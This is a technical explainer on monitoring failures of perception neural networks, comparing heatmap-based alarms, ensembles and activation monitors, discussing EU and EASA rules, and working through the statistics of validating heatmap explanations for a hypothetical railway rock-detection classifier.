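These results are less impressive than they look. More than half of the alarms were false in a simulation where the car left the road about five times a lap. Stocco and colleagues also write that they counted false alarms on sunny laps with the undamaged network, but elsewhere they say they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the first description is right, a monitor that detected only snow, or only a damaged network, would have scored well. A railway would need to know how often the alarm goes off in snow when the classifier is working properly.

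The explanation for why the alarm works is also doubtful. The researchers expected heatmaps to become fainter and more scattered before a failure, but the alarm goes off when the score is high. The plain average still caught 89% of failures.

### Asking several networks instead

Two of ThirdEye's inventors later helped to test it against a simpler idea. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, used deep ensembles. They trained *N* copies of DAVE-2 from different random starting weights, gave each copy the same image, and measured how far the answers *y<sub>n</sub>* spread around their mean *ȳ*:

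σ² = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*n*</sub> (*y<sub>n</sub>* − *ȳ*)².

If five networks output steering angles of 2°, 3°, 2°, 3° and 2.5°, the variance is 0.2. If the angles are −10°, −5°, 0°, 5° and 10°, the variance is 50, and at least some of the networks must be wrong. An alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, requires training only one network, which is run many times with random units switched off.

The table shows results averaged over the same three groups of simulations and all three warning times. *F*<sub>3</sub> combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 10*PR*/(9*P* + *R*), which gives recall more weight.

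| Monitor | Precision | Recall | *F*<sub>3</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66% |

The ensembles' main advantage was fewer false alarms. Three seconds before a failure, the ensemble of 50 had 84% recall and 89% precision, while ThirdEye had 82% recall and 24% precision. The small ensemble also took 2.5 milliseconds per image, while ThirdEye, which has to compute a heatmap each time, took about 105 times as long as the ensembles.

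ThirdEye did worse here than in 2022, partly because Grewal and colleagues calculated the windows differently. The original simulations had run on different machines, so a fixed window of 15 frames covered different lengths of time. Grewal and colleagues used each simulation's actual frame rate and counted 265 failures. SelfOracle, now with a stricter threshold, did better than ThirdEye overall, although ThirdEye was still clearly better on the damaged networks.

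The researchers reported each monitor at the threshold that worked best in the test, but this doesn't explain the ensembles' lead, since the ensembles did well at every threshold. However, the ensembles consisted of newly trained, sound networks. On the laps with damaged networks, they were apparently judging pictures from a car that another network was steering, and they may have disagreed because the car was already drifting towards the edge of the road. An ensemble is therefore useful as a second opinion, but its disagreement doesn't measure the uncertainty of the network steering the car.

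### Heatmap alarms for classifiers

A classifier already provides a confidence score, so a heatmap alarm has to improve on it. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays in 2026, with 303,768 decisions for each of two networks. They built an error detector from the network's confidence at the training hospital, then added the concentration of attribution inside the chest. Adding concentration never raised the area under the curve by more than 0.011. For the convolutional network, the relation between concentration and correctness reversed between hospitals, which made the detector worse when they moved it. They recommend basing monitoring on confidence instead of heatmaps.

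This is the most relevant result for a railway because it concerns real classifiers at new sites, but it covers only one way of turning a heatmap into a number, and others have had some success. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) used the size of an explanation as the warning signal. For small classifiers trained on handwritten digits, size was better than confidence at picking out traffic signs and everyday photographs, which were absent from the training data. But photographs are easy to tell from digits, while the rocks camera 12 missed appear in ordinary pictures of track.

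*Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) proposes keeping more of the explanation's content by using "semantic heatmaps", which record concepts instead of pixels. For each class, the software prepares one summary heatmap from correct decisions and another from errors. It flags a new image if the image's heatmap overlaps more with the error summary. An engineer could then read which concepts led to the flag. However, the method needs a collection of past errors and might miss an error unlike any of them.

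### Other signals

Several monitors from 2025 and 2026 do not use heatmaps. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors the activations inside a detector that finds road users in laser scans. It summarises each channel of two layers with five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and a small network uses these statistics from four successive scans to detect missed objects. Its AUROC was 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used one scan at a time. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, it also flagged 75.9% of the scans without one.

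The detector's confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.436. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, which raises the highest confidence score in the scan. A missed object may also have no score. The advice to rely on confidence in classifiers therefore doesn't automatically apply to detectors.

Outside knowledge helped more in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* by Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026). Their monitor compares the internal features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts each set of features into a list of 64 numbers, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, and computes

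*s* = (*e*<sub>1</sub> · *e*<sub>2</sub>) / (‖*e*<sub>1</sub>‖ ‖*e*<sub>2</sub>‖).

A value near 1 means that the two lists point in nearly the same direction. Random lists of this length are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the monitor should raise an alarm by default when it cannot interpret an input.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained the monitor on images labelled by whether the detector had missed anyone, and set the threshold so that it rejected 5% of the images in which the detector had missed no one. The detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. Monitors that look only for unfamiliar images barely helped, because the detector often missed people in familiar ones. On drawings, tattoos, bad weather and other unusual pictures, the new monitor raised the average share of people found from 29.1% to only 34.2%. The researchers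 claim about 85% for both settings in their conclusion, which contradicts their table.

The monitor may simply have learned to flag crowded images, which should fail more often because an image counts as a failure if the detector misses even one person. Flagging crowds would be useful, but an engineer would learn little from it about why the detector overlooked a particular person.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used only operating conditions (weather, type of road, time of day and image quality). Their software sorted driving pictures into ten groups by condition and learned a readable rule for each. Two groups were unreliable, one of them city streets on clear nights with poor visibility.

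They measured three things that any railway should also measure. Safety gain is the share of images in which the monitor catches an error, residual hazard is the share in which an error gets through, and availability cost is the share in which the monitor rejects a correct output. After excluding the two unreliable groups, they tested the monitor on the remaining conditions:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
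|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 1.8% | 39.7% | 1.4% |
| Random guesses | 20.2% | 19.4% | 23.6% |

The rules rarely interrupted the system, but they caught few errors. When Salvi and colleagues counted only dangerous misses of a stopped car ahead, the rules caught none and still rejected about 3% of the images. The researchers argue that little safety was left to gain after the exclusions. That is plausible for the dangerous misses, which were rare, but not for errors in general, since roughly 40% of the remaining images contained an error.

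### Auditing a monitor

A monitor may predict errors well and still add nothing to what the operator already knows. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, designed an audit around this problem. They studied one network that draws lane maps and another that plans a car's path, and asked three questions:

- Do errors become more common when the network's internal activations look unusual?
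- Can a program trained on labelled failures predict new ones from the activations?
- Do the activations improve a predictor that already has the network's output and other visible information, such as the car's speed?

The answer to the second question was yes. The table shows the AUROC for three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Activations only | Visible information only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
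| Lane map wrong by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road's edge | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

Adding the activations never produced a statistically clear improvement. The path result alone would be weak evidence, because the researchers calculated the error from the planned path, which was part of the visible information. They therefore also tested failures such as touching the road's edge, which depend on a map that the predictor didn't have.

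A weaker comparison would have made the activations look indispensable. On a broader measure of path failures, the activations (0.844) scored higher than the planned path (0.815) and the car's motion (0.753) when each was paired only with the driving command, but all the visible information together scored higher still (0.900).

Advani and colleagues also found a monitor that scored well for the wrong reason. The driving command alone, which tells the network which way to go, predicted errors in the car's heading with an AUROC of 0.795. Such errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the command mostly indicated whether the car was turning. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance.

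The railway could audit a heatmap alarm in the same way. The engineer would predict the classifier's errors from its score, the camera number, the time of day and the image's brightness, then add the heatmap score and test both versions on the same new images. If the comparison left out the camera number, a heatmap score that merely differed between cameras could look like a good error detector.

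### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If failures occur in a share *p* of images, and the monitor has sensitivity *S* and false-alarm rate *F*, the share of its alarms that are real is

*pS* / (*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Suppose the classifier fails on 1 image in 1,000, and the monitor has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Among 100,000 images there are 100 failures, and the monitor catches 95. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900 images, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, correspond to actual failures.

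The next table repeats the calculation with other values. The rows for TRIM assume that its measured rates would stay the same on a system with 1 failure in 1,000 images. In the actual test, about 15% of the scans contained a miss.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| TRIM, high sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.759 | 95 | 75,824 | 0.1% |
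| TRIM, lower sensitivity | 0.50 | 0.239 | 50 | 23,876 | 0.2% |
| Needed for about half to be real | 0.95 | 0.001 | 95 | 100 | 49% |

At one image per second, one camera takes about 28 hours to record 100,000 images, so the monitor in the first row would raise a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. These false alarms would come in bursts, because a shadow that triggers one usually stays in view for many images. A dispatcher would have fewer than 4,995 separate interruptions, but still far too many to stop a train for each one.

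The same monitor could be valuable for work that isn't urgent. An engineer who reviewed only the flagged images would look at 5,090 instead of 100,000 and see 95 of the 100 failures.

ThirdEye's threshold allows a false-alarm rate of 5% in normal driving, the same as in the example. It reached a precision of 44% in a simulation with many failures. If only 1 in 1,000 windows contained a failure, its precision would be about 2%, even with a recall of 99%.

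### Predicting an error without finding its cause

Even if a heatmap alarm predicted errors well, the heatmaps would not necessarily show why the errors happen.

ThirdEye's scores do not depend on where the bright regions of a heatmap are. If the pixels of every heatmap were rearranged according to one fixed random pattern, each map would become meaningless speckle, but its average over all pixels would stay the same. The average change from one map to the next would also stay the same, because every pixel would still be compared with its own earlier value. The alarm based on the change score would catch the same 99% of failures with heatmaps that nobody could read, so its success is not evidence that the bright regions mark the cause.

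An alarm can also predict errors because both are more common under the same conditions. For example, the railway's classifier might make more errors at night because rocks are hard to see, while camera noise at night raises the heatmap score whether or not the classifier is right.

| | Images | Errors | Flagged images | Errors among flagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 | 1 (2%) |
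| Night | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| Together | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 850 | 81 (9.5%) |

Overall, flagged images have an error rate of 9.5%, against 3.4% for the rest. But among daytime images alone, or nighttime images alone, the alarm doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the time of day would predict errors better. An engineer who studied the flagged heatmaps would see speckle from the camera noise and might try to remove it, which wouldn't make the rocks any easier to see.

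A heatmap may also mark the cause of an error without triggering an alarm. At camera 7, the classifier responds to the caption in every picture, so a faithful method would often highlight the caption during normal operation. If the threshold were based on those heatmaps, the caption would count as normal, and the monitor could miss every false alarm that the caption causes. ThirdEye's test with damaged networks avoided this problem because the researchers set the threshold with the undamaged network, but a railway that knew of an undamaged classifier would install it instead of monitoring a damaged one.

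### Heatmaps on the dashboard

Heatmaps may still be useful at run time for a person to look at. Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, displayed them in a research vehicle next to a separate estimate of the network's uncertainty. Their maps come from attention weights that the transformer computes anyway, which avoids most of the computation ThirdEye requires. The whole detector took an average of 24.4 milliseconds per scan.

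Beemelmanns and colleagues first checked the maps with deletion tests on recorded drives. Removing the regions with the most attention reduced the area under the detection-score curve to 12.2, compared with 17.3 for regions chosen by Grad-CAM and 52.2 for random regions. This is good evidence that the marked regions matter to the detector, within the usual limits of deletion tests. However, the tested network used cameras and laser scans, while the one in the vehicle used only laser scans and had further training on other data. They showed that the display works in real time but did not test whether it helps anyone notice a fault.

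## Putting together a validation for one monitoring system

Several official documents call for explanations of AI systems but give very little guidance on how to test whether an explanation is right. An operator who wants to rely on heatmaps therefore has to design that test.

### What the aviation agency asks for

The most detailed requirements come from aviation. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, has published a concept paper for companies that want approval for machine learning. Issue 02 lists 19 objectives under explainability, although several concern confidence scores, monitoring and data recording. EASA describes the paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance.

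The paper separates explanations for engineers, certifiers and accident investigators from explanations for the people who operate the system. Explanations for the first group should at least help to strengthen the link between input and output, detect bias left in the trained model, and show that the model has no unintended behaviours. Reliance on the caption on camera 7 would count as both a bias and an unintended behaviour. The applicant should also document the methods used, for which EASA gives saliency maps as an example.

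Explanations given to operators should be clear, relevant, timely and valid. Most of the objectives for these qualities come with advice on how to meet them, such as how much detail to show in an emergency. Under Objective EXP-17, the applicant should ensure "the validity of the specified explanation", but this objective comes with no advice, so the applicant has to decide what would prove that an explanation is valid.

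Some systems don't need to provide explanations to their operators. EASA expects no special explanations for tools that leave people's work unchanged, such as a display that makes other aircraft easier to see. By the same reasoning, dispatchers might not need explanations from a track monitor that only adds one more alert to their screens, but its engineers would.

EASA has since moved towards formal rules, publishing a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (Czech civil aviation authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, explainability is part of the framework, and a second proposal will connect the framework to existing aviation law. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which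 adds further AI techniques and covers operations in which no human may be present. Comments are due by 12 August 2026.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act's duties on transparency and human oversight apply to high-risk systems. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisation using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the circumstances known to affect accuracy, which would include a caption that causes false alarms. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't require a heatmap.

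The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They must also stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. Neither article includes a test for whether an explanation is correct.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties in the summer of 2026. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

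Neither date applies directly to a track monitor covered by the EU's rail interoperability directive. That directive is in Section B of Annex I, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to products in that section. Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. The European Commission's *Article 106* requires rule-makers to take the high-risk requirements into account in future rail rules on AI safety components. This requirement has applied since 27 July 2026.

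Whether a monitor counts as a "safety component" also depends on the provider's stated purpose, because the 2026 regulation limits the term to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A monitor sold to warn of fallen rocks would qualify, but the same classifier sold only to plan track cleaning might not.

### Explanations in a safety case

Safety engineers usually collect their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents part of a safety case for a network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The network uses 25 hospital measurements instead of images. Its AUROC was 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, a simpler model whose weights people can read.

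The argument is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the network meets its safety requirement, which is to make timely predictions. A claim below it is that the predictions rest on clinically valid factors, and an attribution method provides the evidence. The method ranked the patient's level of sedation and the oxygen supply highest and scored ethnicity, gender and age near zero, as clinicians expected.

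That agreement shows that the explanation is plausible. To show that it is also faithful, the branch relies on a second claim, that the attribution method is a reasonable choice. Jia, McDermid and colleagues support that claim with technical arguments, for instance that the method still works when the network's output is saturated. They did not test the method on a network with a known fault. A validation on known failures would supply the missing evidence.

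They acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate explanation methods. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety", and that clinical trials will often be needed as well.

Explanations are even harder to connect to a numerical safety requirement, such as the railway limit of one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. To demonstrate this rate directly with 95% confidence, the railway would need about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure, which twenty cameras running day and night would take about 1,700 years to accumulate.

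A heatmap validation can't shorten that wait, because it measures the share of faults that engineers find. To turn this share into dangerous failures per hour, the railway would also need to know how many such faults a classifier has, how often each one hides a rock, and how often rocks fall. A realistic safety case would therefore use heatmaps to support a narrower claim, such as "engineers searched for shortcuts of this kind with a method that finds at least 90% of them". Other parts of the case would cover detection tests at each camera, second sensors and track patrols.

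### Stating the claim and collecting the cases

The rest of this example uses invented figures. The railway has found the caption fault in version 1 of its classifier and trained version 2 on better-balanced images. It now wants to know whether heatmaps would reveal any similar faults in version 2. It writes down this claim:

*An engineer looks at the 50 highest-scoring pictures of clear track from one camera, with their heatmaps. If a fixed mark in the picture is raising the scores, the engineer will name it in at least 90% of cases. If no fixed mark is doing so, the engineer will name one in at most 10% of cases.*

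A fixed mark is a small, visible feature that stays in the same place, such as a caption or a smear on the lens. The claim does not cover fog, blur, moving shadows, or rocks that the classifier misses because a cue is absent. Those misses are the more dangerous part of the caption fault.

**Documented failures.** The railway and two neighbouring lines recorded 900 false alarms with version 1. Their engineers trace the causes by erasing marks from the pictures and pasting them into others, without looking at heatmaps. They find 21 marks that raise the scores: eight lens smears, six captions, four reflective posts, a spider's web, a cluster of dead pixels and a sticker on a camera housing. They keep the version 1 weights to compute heatmaps for these cases later.

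**Planted failures.** Three of those types occurred only once, and two other likely types, contractors' logos and black borders, didn't occur at all. The railway plants 12 faults of each of these five types, 60 in total, by training classifiers with version 2's design on altered images. It varies the mark's position, its size and how strongly it is linked to obstructions. It measures how many alarms each mark causes and makes sure that some of the faults are weak.

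**Negative controls.** Each planted fault gets a twin classifier as its control. For half of the twins, the mark appears equally often in training images with and without obstructions, and for the other half it never appears. The railway will report the two kinds separately. The control for each documented fault is a similarly conspicuous mark at another camera, which tests that pasted and erased it have shown to be harmless. This makes 81 faults and 81 controls, and the railway has to train 120 classifiers.

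### Fixing the rules before the test

The railway sets aside 20 faults and their 20 controls for development. Engineers may use these to compare methods and settings as often as they like, but they cannot access the other 61 faults and 61 controls until the test. Cases from the same camera go into the same set, because otherwise the engineers could tune the method on a smear that turns up again in the test.

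They then write down every choice that could change the result:

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Score to explain | The "obstructed" logit |
| Method | Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer |
| Display | The same colour scale for every picture |
| Pictures | The 50 highest-scoring pictures of clear track from each camera |
| Correct answer | The engineer names the mark and points to its centre |
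| Pass mark | At most 2 of the 61 faults missed, and a mark wrongly named in at most 2 of the 61 controls |

A method that finds exactly 90% of faults has about a 5% chance of missing at most two of 61. If the railway tried ten settings on the locked cases and reported the best, the chance that at least one setting passed by luck could rise to about 40%.

Someone who won't read the cases gives all 122 of them code numbers and shuffles them. Six engineers read about 20 cases each with heatmaps, without knowing which cases are faults or how many faults there are. For each case, they name a mark or write "none". Because an engineer might guess that a caption is to blame just by seeing it, six other engineers read the same cases without heatmaps. The difference between the two groups' results shows what the heatmaps add.

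Once all the answers are in, the team checks every named mark by pasting and erasing it, with 200 pictures for each kind of edit. The team also makes the same edits with a patch of plain ballast to see how much editing alone changes the scores.

This check may show that a mark in a supposed control does raise the scores. The control is then unsound, and the railway removes it under a rule written beforehand. The railway should also investigate straight away, because the heatmaps may have revealed a fault that nobody knew about.

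### How many failures are enough

Suppose a method finds every fault in a test of *n* independent faults. If its true sensitivity is *p*, the chance of that result is *p<sup>n</sup>*. The lowest sensitivity that the result supports with 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

*p* = 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For *n* = 30 this gives 0.905, so finding 30 out of 30 faults supports a sensitivity of only about 90%. Showing 95% takes 59 out of 59, and showing 99% takes 299 out of 299. If the method misses any, the test has to be larger:

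| Sensitivity to show | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The railway could have used 29 faults and allowed no misses. But a very good method, with a true sensitivity of 98%, would fail that test 44% of the time. With 61 faults and two misses allowed, the same method would fail only 12% of the time.

The same numbers apply to the controls. If at most 2 of 61 controls lead to a wrong answer, the false-alarm rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. A sensitivity of at least 90% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% give a likelihood ratio of at least 9, enough to raise the probability of a suspected failure from 10% to 50%.

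Only 16 of the 61 test faults are documented faults that arose by themselves; the rest were planted. Even if the engineers found all 16, they could claim a sensitivity of only 83% for faults of this kind. The 90% claim therefore depends on the planted faults being about as hard to find as real ones, and the railway should report the two groups separately so readers can judge whether they are.

### Why related failures count for less

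The caption on camera 7 caused 410 of the 900 false alarms. If a heatmap reveals the caption in one of them, it will probably do so in the other 409 too, so the railway counts all 410 as one failure. One success in one trial only supports the claim that sensitivity is at least 5%.

Partly related failures fall somewhere in between. A common approximation for the number of independent cases they are worth is

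*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of failures in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose a test has 60 failures, six from each of ten cameras, with a correlation of 0.5. They are worth about 60/3.5 ≈ 17 independent failures. Finding all 60 would then support a sensitivity of 84%, instead of the 95% that the simple formula gives.

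A perfect result also makes ρ impossible to estimate, because the results don't vary. The safe choice is to count each cause once, unless the railway has good evidence from elsewhere that ρ is low. Cases read by the same engineer are also related, which is one reason to use six engineers.

### Failures of a new type

The calculation for 61 faults applies only to new faults of the same eight types, in about the same proportions. Adding more smears and captions to the test would not extend it to a type that nobody has thought of.

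The records can be used to estimate roughly how common new types are. Under the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next case will be of a new type is the share of cases whose type has appeared only once. Three of the 21 documented marks were the only ones of their type, so the chance is about 14%. If heatmaps find 90% of marks of known types and none of new types, their overall sensitivity is 0.86 × 0.90, or 77%. The true share of new types is probably higher than 14%, because the records contain only faults that somebody managed to trace.

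The railway can test whether success carries over to new types by choosing the settings using seven types, testing them on the eighth, and repeating this until each type has been left out once. But this gives only eight results. Success on all eight would support a rate of at least 69% for new types, and only if new types resemble the old ones as much as the old ones resemble each other. They may not, because engineers planted five of the eight types, choosing ones they could imagine and paste into a picture. A change in the light each autumn is harder to imagine as a cue and harder to plant.

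The claim in the safety case should therefore name the types that the test covered. For other types, the railway needs checks that don't depend on guessing the cue, such as comparing error rates between cameras or testing on matched pairs of obstructed and clear pictures.

### Repeating the validation after retraining

Jia, McDermid and colleagues say that developers should regenerate explanations whenever they update the model. The known failures also need rechecking, because retraining can fix some of them. If version 2 no longer responds to the caption, the camera 7 pictures become a negative control. Testing all 21 documented marks on new weights, with 400 edited pictures each, takes 8,400 classifier runs, which is little computation compared with training.

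The planted cases take longer to replace. If the railway has only added training images, it could repeat the test with fewer cases, all of them new, and look for a clear drop in performance. If it has changed the network's design, it should repeat the whole validation.

### When the heatmaps fail but the classifier passes

Suppose version 2 does well in its own tests. It detects rocks at all twenty cameras, and pasting in the caption no longer changes its output. The heatmap validation gives these results:

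| | Faults found | Controls with a wrongly named mark |
|---|---|---|
| With heatmaps | 57 of 61 | 14 of 61 |
| Without heatmaps | 44 of 61 | 8 of 61 |
| Pass mark | At least 59 | At most 2 |

The heatmaps fail on both counts. The railway can no longer claim that it searched version 2 for shortcuts with a method that finds at least 90% of them, so it has to remove that branch from the safety case. The failure isn't evidence against version 2 itself, because its detection tests didn't use the heatmaps. But if no other branch deals with unknown shortcuts, the safety case has a gap, and the railway should delay approval or restrict the system, for instance by keeping the track patrols and using the alarms only as an extra warning.

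If the validation fails, the engineers should not change the settings and run the same 122 cases again. Once they have seen the answers, those cases are development cases, and a second attempt needs new ones. The old cases can still help to explain the failure. If most of the wrong answers came from twins trained without the mark, the heatmaps may have accurately shown that those twins reacted slightly to an unfamiliar feature.

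The engineers may still want to use the heatmaps to find leads. Suppose one camera in ten has a mark that raises the scores. Among 1,000 cameras, engineers with heatmaps would find 93 of the 100 faults and blame a harmless mark at 207 other cameras. Without heatmaps, they would find 72 faults and blame a harmless mark at 118 cameras. Using the heatmaps would give them 21 more faults and 89 more false leads. The extra faults are worth the extra false leads if the engineers check every lead by editing the images, since each check takes only a few hundred runs.

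A dispatcher can't run that check while a train is approaching, and fewer than a third of the marks identified from heatmaps would be real causes. The railway should keep these heatmaps off the dispatcher's screen, or at least avoid presenting them as the reason for an alarm.
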